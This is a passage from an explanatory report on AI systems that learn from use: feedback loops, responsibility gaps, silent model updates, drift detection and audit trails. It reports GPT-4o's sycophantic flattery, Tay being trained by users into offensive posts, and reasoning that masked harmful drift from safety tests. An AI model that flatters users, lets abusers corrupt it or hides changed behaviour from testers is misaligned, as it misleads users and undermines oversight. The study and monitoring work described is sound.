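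The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it had not actively announced it, and the release notes gave too little information.

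We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much the ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once and gives no comparison with and without the ratings. Even so, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, though they doubt the evidence from Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### When people pick up a system's errors

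Working with an AI system can change users' judgement, which makes their ratings a less reliable guide. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

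The researchers trained an AI system on these answers, and it amplified their small bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time. Noise in the answers caused much of this amplification. When the researchers trained the system on correct labels, changing just enough of them to create the same bias, it did not amplify the bias. When they used random labels with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

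New participants then did the task, first alone and later with the system. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the system's. Alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the system, they chose it in 56.3% of their initial answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. The system had learned from the first group and did not change while the new participants used it.

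People also underestimated this influence. In another experiment, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from algorithms whose answers followed fixed rules. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

This makes users worse judges of a system they are helping to train. A person who has picked up its bias will tend to see biased answers as correct and reward them. Suppose 30% of users check the assistant's answer about the login code at first. The blunt answer then wins by 62% to 59%, so training favours the truthful answer. If regular praise makes people less careful and the share who check falls to 20%, the flattering answer wins by 66% to 58%. The next round of training would make flattery more common, which could reduce checking further.

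Glickman and Sharot demonstrated each half of this loop but not what happens when it repeats, because they did not retrain the AI system on the answers of the people it had influenced.

### Using approval without relying on it

The loop can also work in people's favour. In the dot experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm saw their own average error fall from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. User feedback also corrects faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, participants' feedback made a weak email classifier more accurate. Han and colleagues found that responses likely to get hearts were also generally more helpful. A company that ignored its users would miss faults its own testers never thought to look for.

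One safeguard is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on feedback from a language model that played the customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their needs. They then had 200 people shop with one version or the other, without training either version further.

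| Training | Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A benefit of 1 means the person bought the cheapest suitable product, 0 means they bought nothing, and −1 means they bought something unsuitable. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two versions.

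Real outcomes, such as a bug that surfaces weeks later, can come too late for a company like Cursor, which trains on reactions to its current version. Simulating outcomes avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the assistant's answer can't influence the simulation. However, an inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice.

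In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later in 2025, it reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured usefulness over time. Longer-term measures help only when users eventually find out that the advice was wrong, because someone who never finds out may be just as satisfied a month later.

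Companies can also ask someone other than the user to judge the answers. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. An outside rater has less reason to enjoy praise for someone else's code, and Williams and colleagues note that a model usually can't tailor its answer to a rater it has no information about. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced and still accepted many wrong answers, so experience alone is not enough. Experts also need time and the means to check answers, which makes them expensive, so a company may be able to use them for only a sample of responses.

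Finally, developers can test a system in ways that don't depend on approval. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Such tests have to cover the situations where the problem occurs. In Williams and colleagues' study, extra safety training improved scores on standard tests, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. For the login code, a developer could plant known flaws in sample programs and count how often the assistant points them out. Flattery would not raise that score, and the test would remain fair as long as the developer didn't train the assistant on the same programs.

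## Who is responsible for what a system learned in use?

In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o flattered people, though OpenAI had not intended this and the users whose thumbs-up ratings went into its training had not asked for it. If someone had come to harm by following its advice to act on impulse, it would have been hard to say who was to blame. Such a case may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and argued that machines that learn would make such gaps increasingly common.

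### Matthias's argument

Normally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. If someone using a candle properly burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that a manual passes control from the maker to the operator, because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps changing after it leaves the factory. His argument runs as follows:

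1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows the relevant facts and has control over it.
2. If a machine keeps learning in use, its maker and operator can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Nobody else can either.
4. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for some of the things the machine does.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but this doesn't predict any particular wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker must permit them.

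Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concludes that society has to deal with the gap. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But the law can make someone pay without finding them at fault, so the argument is strongest as a claim about moral blame.

### How much control does responsibility require?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, rejects the first premise. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment, but is responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. Earlier control can therefore be enough if the person knew what might happen. Control is still relevant, since the driver controlled the decision to set off. The chapter accepts that there may still be a gap in responsibility when nobody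 could have foreseen the consequences.

Much then depends on how precisely a person has to foresee a harm. Matthias sets a high standard: even knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out errors. But we hold the driver responsible even though the driver couldn't predict when the seizure would come or who would be in the way. By the standard we apply to the driver, the lift's manufacturer could foresee that a system trained to reduce average waits would sometimes leave one person waiting a long time. It could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

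The second premise fits some systems better than others. Matthias had in mind machines that act where their creators can't observe them, such as a vehicle on Mars. Cursor and OpenAI run their models on servers they control and can monitor how people use them. They did not predict the unwanted changes in Composer and GPT-4o, but they detected and reversed them. By then, people had used the altered versions. A hospital that retrains a model on its own computers is closer to the case Matthias described, because the original developer may never see the result.

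*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. It points out that no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame one individual. But anyone with some control can still have some responsibility.

When several people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to work out how much responsibility each of them has. This is known as the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people clearly had some responsibility, even though it was hard to divide among them. Many failures of learning systems may be like this. Matthias's third premise requires the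 stronger condition that nobody had enough knowledge or control to be responsible at all.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that systems that don't learn can produce gaps too. The last column of this table applies their scheme to learning in use.

| Gap | What people can't do | Example | Main causes | What learning in use adds |
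|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Fairly blame anyone for a wrong | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Unpredictability, opacity, many contributors | Behaviour that did not exist when the maker tested the system |
| Moral accountability | Explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI | Opacity, trade secrecy, complicated chains of decisions | Explanations that go out of date |
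| Public accountability | Get an explanation from a public body | Contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain errors in US welfare systems | Outsourcing, data passing between organisations | Another group of contributors, the users |
| Active responsibility | Recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | A manager who thinks a product's effects on people's well-being are not her concern | Poor training, workplace culture, pressure from superiors | Duties that users may not know they have |

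Learning in use directly creates only the culpability gap, although it can make the other gaps worse. The doctor can't explain her diagnostic system's diagnosis because the system is opaque. It finishes training before anyone uses it, so learning in use isn't the cause. The welfare contractors could have withheld explanations just as easily if their software had been simple and never changed.

The gaps therefore need different remedies. A more explainable model would help the doctor, but might not help anyone assign blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that experts may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour afterwards even when nobody could have predicted it.

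Their own proposal is to design systems for "meaningful human control", which requires, among other things, at least one person who understands what the system can and can't do and knows that others may hold her responsible for it. They acknowledge that systems able to reprogram themselves may not meet this standard. The proposal is therefore partly a reason not to deploy some learning systems. It helps less in deciding who is to blame after one has caused harm.

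### Answering for the decision to deploy

Even if nobody could predict what a system would learn, someone decided to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing its behaviour is not predictable enough. They are less sure about the system's engineers, who usually have less say in such decisions.

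This works well when the decision was reckless. But a hospital might adopt a learning tool after careful tests because it expects the tool to save lives. If the tool then harms someone, the hospital has to answer for its decision but may be able to justify it. If it can, nobody is to blame for the harm. Matthias anticipated this problem. He allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safer system to choose.

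### Is the gap new, or real?

Others think philosophers have exaggerated the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 paper by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI systems to bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept AI systems if designers reduce the total risk and the risk to each person, and make failures as rare as technology allows.

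Engineers and courts broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but people dispute what counts as reasonable care for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to letting technical experts decide what is feasible. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done. Learning in use creates a further difficulty because a test of a learning system may be a poor guide to the version people are using a month later, whereas an inspector who approves a bridge can expect it to behave in much the same way.

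*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that because an AI system can't bear any responsibility, the people who design, deploy and operate it bear all of it. But this doesn't follow, because earthquakes can't bear responsibility either, and people aren't to blame for every earthquake.

A more modest view is that a gap could exist without being a serious problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that punishment serves mainly to prevent further wrongs and to affirm the victim's worth, and that there are other ways to do both, such as having a programmer fix the system and honouring the dead with a funeral. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would reply that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, so a programmer may not look for a failure until someone has died.

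### Tracing responsibility to the training goal

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) starts from the fact that someone has to choose what a machine-learning system will optimise for. Other people then select its training data, decide where to deploy it, give it instructions, and monitor and correct it after release. Hilbert argues that each of them is responsible according to how specific their intentions were and what they knew or should have known, so someone who intended the harm is more to blame than someone who was reckless or negligent. This chain of human intentions would break only if a system could replace its own goals with ones unconnected to any human's, which Hilbert says no existing system can do.

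Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions came from Cursor's decision about what to penalise, even though nobody at Cursor wanted the habit.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The company shapes the odds, though it doesn't choose which side comes up, and it should answer for the risks those odds create. If a rare result is dangerous, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who rolls the die.

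When a system learns in use, the odds of harm change after it is sold. Suppose harm occurs if a six-sided die lands on the same number five times in a row. With a fair die, the chance in five rolls is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If use gradually weights the die until one side comes up half the time and the others remain equally likely, the chance rises to about 3%. The original warning then understates the danger by a factor of about 40. Hilbert lists behaviour after deployment among the problems that still need reform, and says companies, deployers and users need clearer duties to monitor it.

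A difficulty remains even if those duties are clear. Someone chose the goal of every machine-learning system, so tracing intentions will always lead to a person, whether or not that person did anything wrong. Hilbert uses foreseeability to decide how much blame that person deserves, but Matthias questions whether anyone can foresee what a learning machine will do. Hilbert answers that the person only has to foresee the kind of harm, not the particular event. That is reasonable, but there may still be a gap in responsibility when a system learns to do something of an entirely new kind.

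### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level in a tank. The operators misjudged it and shut off emergency pumps. Managers had known about a recurring filter problem and kept the reactor running, but a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error". In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and made the autopilot disconnect. The plane crashed, killing 228 people. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the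 sensors on other planes.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Early on, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The article also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because investigators had found the software fault by the time the story became public. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also cites evidence from Noh that ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved.

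None of Elish's cases depended on a system learning from its operator. Such learning could make operators more likely to be blamed unfairly, because they would have helped to teach the system as well as being present when it failed. Elish's cases are also a reason to be cautious about *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which calls the user "the most obvious culprit" when a self-driving car hits someone. The person in the car is easy to identify, but may have much less control over the risk than the company that trained the car.

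### When users do the teaching

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Some users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours.

It is unclear how much of Tay's offensive output was learned. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive conversations of its own. A chatbot can repeat a message without learning anything. In that case, the user who wrote the message is clearly responsible for its words, and Microsoft is responsible for building a chatbot that would repeat them to the public. No single user wrote the messages that Tay composed itself.

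Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The next day, its head of research apologised and said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. In doing so, Microsoft accepted that anticipating abuse was part of its job.

The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) gives two reasons not to place legal responsibility on individual users. A system's bad behaviour may come from thousands of small contributions, and people may teach it something bad without meaning to or without knowing it is learning from them. The article predicts that the law will give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2017) supports such a duty on ethical grounds, arguing that developers have "an additional burden of care" when software that learns interacts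 with the public.

Tay posted nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, or more than one a second, so Microsoft's staff could not have read each one first. But before releasing Tay, the company could have restricted what it repeated or learned from strangers. Microsoft could have foreseen that some Twitter users would be abusive, so their abuse doesn't excuse the company.

Users can still bear some responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that it may make little sense to hold individuals liable for their small shares of pollution, but that we can still blame them for polluting. The people who deliberately corrupted Tay deserve blame in the same way, however small their individual influence was. A programmer who ignores a suggestion from Cursor's Tab also helps to train it, but she has no reason to expect any harm and is one of many people doing the same. A user's share of responsibility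 should therefore depend on whether she knew she was teaching the system, what she meant to teach it, and how much influence she had.

### Having to explain without being to blame

Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still have to explain it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor who owes an explanation and a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum might be a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

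Bovens was writing about European Union institutions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the idea to AI and adds a final stage, in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the system. This stage is useful for a system that learns, because a company could otherwise accept a penalty and leave the learned behaviour in place.

Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require the actor to have foreseen a particular result. A company can explain what it trained a system to do, what it monitored and why it didn't act sooner, even if nobody could have predicted what the system would learn. A culpability gap therefore doesn't have to lead to an accountability gap. But to give that explanation, the company needs records of which version of the system acted and what that version had learned from.

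Publishing information is not enough for accountability. OpenAI gave a fairly detailed public account of the GPT-4o update, but it chose what to include, and readers of a blog post have no power to demand answers. By Bovens's definition, this is closer to transparency than to accountability.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes finding ways to hold autonomous systems that may have no human operator accountable, or an associated entity such as the system's owner. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* objects that it makes no sense to blame something that other people's reactions can't affect. For the systems people use at work, a company or employer is usually available to give an explanation.

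### An invented case: the triage tool

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool that marks each new patient as urgent or able to wait. Clinicians can overrule it, and the developer retrains it every month on their corrections. Over a year, the tool learns to miss aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery from the heart. A patient with a tear waits four hours and dies.

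Of every 200 patients who arrive with a certain pattern of chest pain, 10 have a tear. At first, the tool marks all 200 as urgent. Clinicians examine them and decide that 120 can wait, but they are wrong about three of those 120.

The clinicians rely partly on how ill a patient looks, which isn't in the tool's data. The data doesn't distinguish between the 200 patients, and clinicians have marked 60% of them as able to wait, so the tool learns to mark all of them as able to wait. If clinicians follow its ratings, all 10 patients with a tear will wait, instead of three. The tool's agreement with the clinicians' original judgements has risen from 40% to 60%, so a developer that tracks agreement will see an improvement.

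New corrections may not solve the problem, because clinicians see patients last if they are marked as able to wait. If one of those patients goes home and another hospital finds the tear, the developer never hears about it.

| | What they knew | What they could do | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the tool learned from corrections, but not that it had begun to miss tears | Test each version on confirmed cases, or restore an older version | To the hospital: why it trained the tool to agree with clinicians, and how it tested the result |
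| Hospital | That the tool could change, and which of its patients turned out to have tears | Compare the tool's ratings with final diagnoses, or stop using it | To the family: why it chose the tool and how it monitored it |
| Clinicians | How their own patients looked, but perhaps not that their corrections trained the tool | Overrule the tool for one patient, but not stop the retraining | To the hospital and the family: their own decisions that day |
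| Patient | Only the symptoms | Ask for help again if they got worse | Nothing, and the family can demand an explanation from the others |

Nobody knew that the tool had become dangerous, but the developer and the hospital could have found out. The developer had every version of the tool and the hospital had the final diagnoses, so together they could have checked whether new versions were missing conditions that older ones had caught. Although the developer could not have predicted this particular death, it could have foreseen that a tool trained to agree with clinicians might get worse at detecting a rare condition, because rare conditions have little effect on overall agreement.

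The clinician on duty when the patient died would probably face the first questions. She should explain why she didn't examine the patient sooner, but she couldn't have seen the trend from her own shifts. If 30 clinicians shared the 120 corrections equally, each made four, and at most three clinicians had wrongly decided that a patient with a tear could wait. Nearly all the corrections were right about the patients concerned, but the developer wrongly treated them as lessons about everyone with the same recorded symptoms.

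The hospital would deserve more of the blame if the developer had advised it to compare ratings with final diagnoses and it had not. The clinicians would deserve some if they had known they were training the tool and, just to shorten the queue, had marked unexamined patients as able to wait.

Perhaps nobody would be to blame if the developer had tested every version on confirmed cases, the hospital had checked its outcomes, and the tool had still failed on a form of the condition that no doctor had recorded. Both organisations would still owe the family an explanation, and the developer would have to correct the tool. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions two proposals that fit such a case. Tigard emphasises a forward-looking responsibility to put things right, and Goetze argues that people can have vicarious responsibility for a system because of their close moral connection to it.

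## Can anyone establish which version of a system acted?

In the invented triage case, the family would want to know why the tool marked the patient as able to wait. The developer retrained the tool every month, so testing the current version might reveal a fault that didn't exist at the time, or miss one that did. An investigator would need records showing which version the developer tested, which version rated the patient, and which corrections turned one into the other.

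If nobody knows which version rated the patient, nobody can tell whether the developer's tests covered it. If the corrections are missing, the developer may find out when the tool began to miss aortic tears but not what caused the change, and the next round of training could repeat the mistake.

### What outsiders can find out

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much of this chain outsiders can reconstruct for commercial language models. A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that is not publicly tied to a named version and date. Their scorecard has 29 questions about model providers, on topics such as version names, change notices and safety tests. One rater answered them for nine providers, using public documents and each provider's API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model). Four more questions covered seven hosting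 services, which run other companies' models.

The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The total hides a sharp difference between publishing safety results and showing which system they describe:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 of 9 |
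| A documented way to keep using one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each general name now points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the version that gave it | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 identifies the tested systems only as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers using the API can choose a snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced its results. Anthropic is the only provider that names the exact version tested, and even its reports include some figures that are the highest from several internal versions.

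A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. But they could see only public evidence, so a provider with excellent internal records could score zero on that question and might be able to produce those records for a court.

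### Why a dated name is not enough

Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes at three layers. Model-layer changes affect the weights, for example through retraining or storing the weights less precisely to save money. System-layer changes affect what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, safety filters, search tools or the rules that route requests between models. Surface-layer changes affect what people get through a particular product, such as when a chatbot switches models mid-conversation.

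A general name can hide all of these. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. A dated snapshot should keep the weights fixed, but the rest of the system can still differ. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Chatbot users may not even have a dated name, since none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

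Some changes to a system are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A complete list of releases would not have shown which users received the degraded responses.

A version name is also only the provider's claim about which system ran. The hosting service Replicate identifies each version with a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents do. This shows that precise identification is practical, although users still have to trust that Replicate runs the version it names.

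*AEX* (2026) proposes attaching signed evidence to each response to link it to the request. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion. A receipt would still help an investigation, because the provider could not later change its account of what it sent.

Song's alternative is a mathematical proof that a response came from a particular configuration, including its hidden instructions, without revealing those instructions. The method is still a prototype. One proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and at the default settings a provider could replace just under half the computation and still pass. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, as do the other cryptographic methods reviewed in *From Models to Services* (2026).

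### Which changes should providers have to report?

Rules that require providers to report "material" or "substantial" changes rarely define those words in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. The last two columns of this table apply these triggers to cases from earlier sections and to other likely changes.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | What it should catch | What it could miss |
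|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | An update that makes a model much better at hacking | A failure in rare cases, such as missed aortic tears |
| Behavioural drift | A large enough shift in responses to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation | Composer's growing habit of asking questions | Changes on other kinds of prompt, or very gradual ones |
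| Component change | A change to instructions, filters, search, routing, tools or computing budget | Disclose the change within a set time | A new safety filter | Retraining that changes only the weights, or an accidental fault |

A capability trigger based on OpenAI's automated tests would probably have missed the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, as the tests themselves did. A drift trigger would have caught it only if some of the prompts invited flattery.

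Gradual change is a particular problem for systems that keep learning. Suppose the drift trigger goes off at a change of five percentage points, and the provider compares each monthly version with the one before. The system could get four points worse every month, or 48 points in a year, without setting off the trigger. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would solve this.

Providers may also train their systems to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They accept that this would only reduce the problem. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they do not say how much change should count.

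### Detecting change from outside

Outsiders can look for unannounced updates by sending a system the same requests repeatedly. The cheapest methods test only whether anything has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

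Only about a quarter of services reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method that needs only the text. They look for prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first words, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If the two words are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts in a set is about 1 in 1,000, so 15 very short requests can be enough to raise suspicion of a change.

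Monitoring 53 services this way for 23 days revealed lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Neither method shows whether a change makes the system better or worse, or whether it comes from the model or the hardware.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test, published in October, that measures whether a model's behaviour has got worse. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another set tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third tests whether it refuses harmful requests. A separate AI model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage of acceptable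 ones.

A language model's answers vary, so some difference between two rounds of testing is normal. Kaplan measured this difference with a null test, which compares two rounds of answers from an unchanged model. On the first set of questions, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is the 5% expected by chance. Someone who tested a model for changes every week would therefore get two or three false alarms a year, and should repeat the test before accusing the provider of changing the model.

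The test's resolution is the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points. With the harmful requests, Kaplan could detect only drifts of 11 points or more.

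To check that the test detects real drift, Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Neither model learned from users. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model scored on the first set of questions than the same model trained only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
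|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning before it answers | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answering directly | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen seemed almost unchanged as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 points worse. Even a few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. A provider that shortened a model's reasoning to save money, without changing the weights, could therefore expose a problem that its safety tests had missed. A record of which version acted has to include the reasoning setting.

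Kaplan did not test real providers' updates, and larger models may behave differently. The questions also look like test questions, so a model that recognised them might behave better than usual, although Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results. For evidence about a commercial system, Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed within two months.

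Outside testing has to start before the harm occurs, because the provider may later replace the version that acted without keeping a copy, and no test could then show how it behaved. Testers may also be breaking their contracts, because six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have rules against building competing products that could apply to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test in good faith and in the public interest.

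### The records a learning system would need

Only the developer and the organisation using a system can record most of what an investigator needs. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a continuous record that combines technical changes with the human decisions behind them. For the triage tool, it might look like this:

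| Record | What it should contain | What it would show after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | A copy of every version used on patients, with its instructions, filters and settings | How each version would have rated this patient |
| Decision log | The version and time of every rating | Which version rated the patient |
| Feedback log | Every correction, the version it responded to and the training run that used it | What may have taught the tool that such patients could wait |
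| Evaluation | The tests done before release, the cases covered and the results | Whether anyone had checked for aortic tears |
| Rollback | An older version ready to restore, and who could restore it | How quickly someone could have withdrawn the faulty version |
| Approval | The person who approved the release, their reasons and any objections | Who has to explain the decision |

The developer could then run the patient's data through all twelve monthly versions and find the first that gave the wrong rating. At one version of Composer every five hours, Cursor would have about 1,750 to search in a year. If a fault persisted in every version after it first appeared, Cursor could find where it began in about 11 steps by testing the middle version and halving the range each time.

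As Ojewale and colleagues point out, a record shows the order of events but not what caused them. The tool might have got worse for some other reason just after a misleading batch of corrections arrived. The developer could test this by retraining the earlier version without those corrections. If the retrained version rated the patient as urgent, that would be good evidence that the corrections caused the fault.

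Investigators also have to know that nobody has altered the record. Ojewale and colleagues give each entry a hash computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A developer in control of the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the researchers suggest registering hashes with an outside service. Neither measure would reveal an event that nobody logged.

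OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o, so it could undo an update that had made the model flatter users. But restoring an old version can bring back old faults and lose later improvements, so the developer should test that version again before relying on it.

OpenAI writes in its account of that update that "we decided to launch the model", but doesn't name who decided. It has since promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Naming an approver makes it harder for responsibility to disappear among many people. But nobody can properly examine a new version every five hours, and an approver who signs them all would mainly be there to take the blame, like the operators Elish describes. A more realistic approach would be for the approver to sign off on the training goal, the tests and the limits for automatic release, and to review any version that falls outside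 those limits.

### Privacy and personal versions

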